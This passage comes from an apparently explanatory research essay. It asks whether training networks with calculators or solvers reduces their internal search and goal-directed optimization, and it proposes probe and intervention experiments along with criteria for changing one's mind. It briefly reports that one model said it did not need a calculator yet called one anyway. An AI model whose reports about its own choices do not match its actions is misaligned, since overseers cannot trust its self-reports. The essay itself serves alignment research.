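Strauss and colleagues tracked only call rates and accuracy. Their setup would suit the other measurements because it is small and the model makes a single choice. Researchers could train one version on problems where a call is always best and another on problems where the best choice depends on the numbers and a penalty for each call, then look for separate estimates of the two options in the activations. Arithmetic problems require little planning, so researchers would still need the route task to test for longer plans.

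### From small networks to large agents

A result from small networks might not hold for a large agent. The Sokoban network was unusually easy to interpret because its activations are arranged in a grid that matches the board, and each plan component stands for one direction of movement. A language model has no similar layout for its possible actions. Garriga-Alonso said he didn't work on language models because it is difficult to probe for their goals.

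The networks in the proposed experiment would also train on only one kind of problem, without the human writing that may reward search in large models. A calculator could reduce search in a network that only finds routes but make no measurable difference in a general assistant.

To narrow this gap, researchers could first repeat the route experiment with networks of several sizes and check whether the effect grows or shrinks. They could then take an open language model, continue its training with and without a calculator, and apply the same probes and interventions to both versions. This would be affordable with a small model, but it could only show how tools affect later learning, because the model would already have whatever search it had learned from text.

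### What is measurable on deployed models

Anyone with access to a deployed model can compare its accuracy with and without a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) does this for several models, using multiplication and GSM-Hard, a set of word problems. On GSM-Hard, the calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model but also made some right ones wrong. A version of Llama 3.2 did worst, gaining 10 correct answers and losing 219, so its score with the tool would be a poor guide to what it can do alone.

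The same work compares models' reports of whether they need a tool with whether they use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing the calculator, yet sometimes called it after reporting no need for it. Asking a deployed model why it chose a tool therefore can't replace examining the choice.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) offered a calculator to web-browsing agents on 215 tasks that involved calculation. Overall performance hardly changed, and GPT-5 almost never used the calculator, perhaps because it could already do the arithmetic.

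Developers can also log tool calls, as the safe-tools proposal recommends, and test how well a model adapts when a request changes the goal. Outside researchers can add probes and interventions to models with public weights, but only the developer can do so for closed models. Giving a closed model a larger thinking budget does not replace the extra-computation test, because the model usually uses that budget to write more reasoning.

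None of these measurements can show how much a deployed model would search internally if it had never had tools. Finding out would require training a second model the same way but without tools, which only a few companies could afford at full scale.

### Results that should change minds

Supporters should stop applying the argument to calculators if the calculator-trained networks compare as many routes as the networks without tools, changing the scores alters their choices just as often, and both results hold on the easy and hard maps. This evidence would be most convincing if the solver-trained networks clearly searched less, since that would show that the experiment could detect a reduction. If the solver made no difference either, supporters would also have to doubt the original argument about hard-coded optimization, at least for networks of this kind.

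A critic should change their mind if methods that reliably detect planted search show that the calculator-trained networks search less among routes and no more among calculator calls. The reduction would have to persist when harder maps make the success rates comparable again. A critic could still reasonably ask for a replication in a language model before accepting that calculators make large agents less likely to search.

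If a network with tools searches over tool calls instead of routes, neither side will have been entirely right. Researchers would then need to find out what the network's scores for calls measure. They might measure how likely a call is to give the correct price, which is a narrow objective, or how likely it is to earn approval, which is a much broader one.
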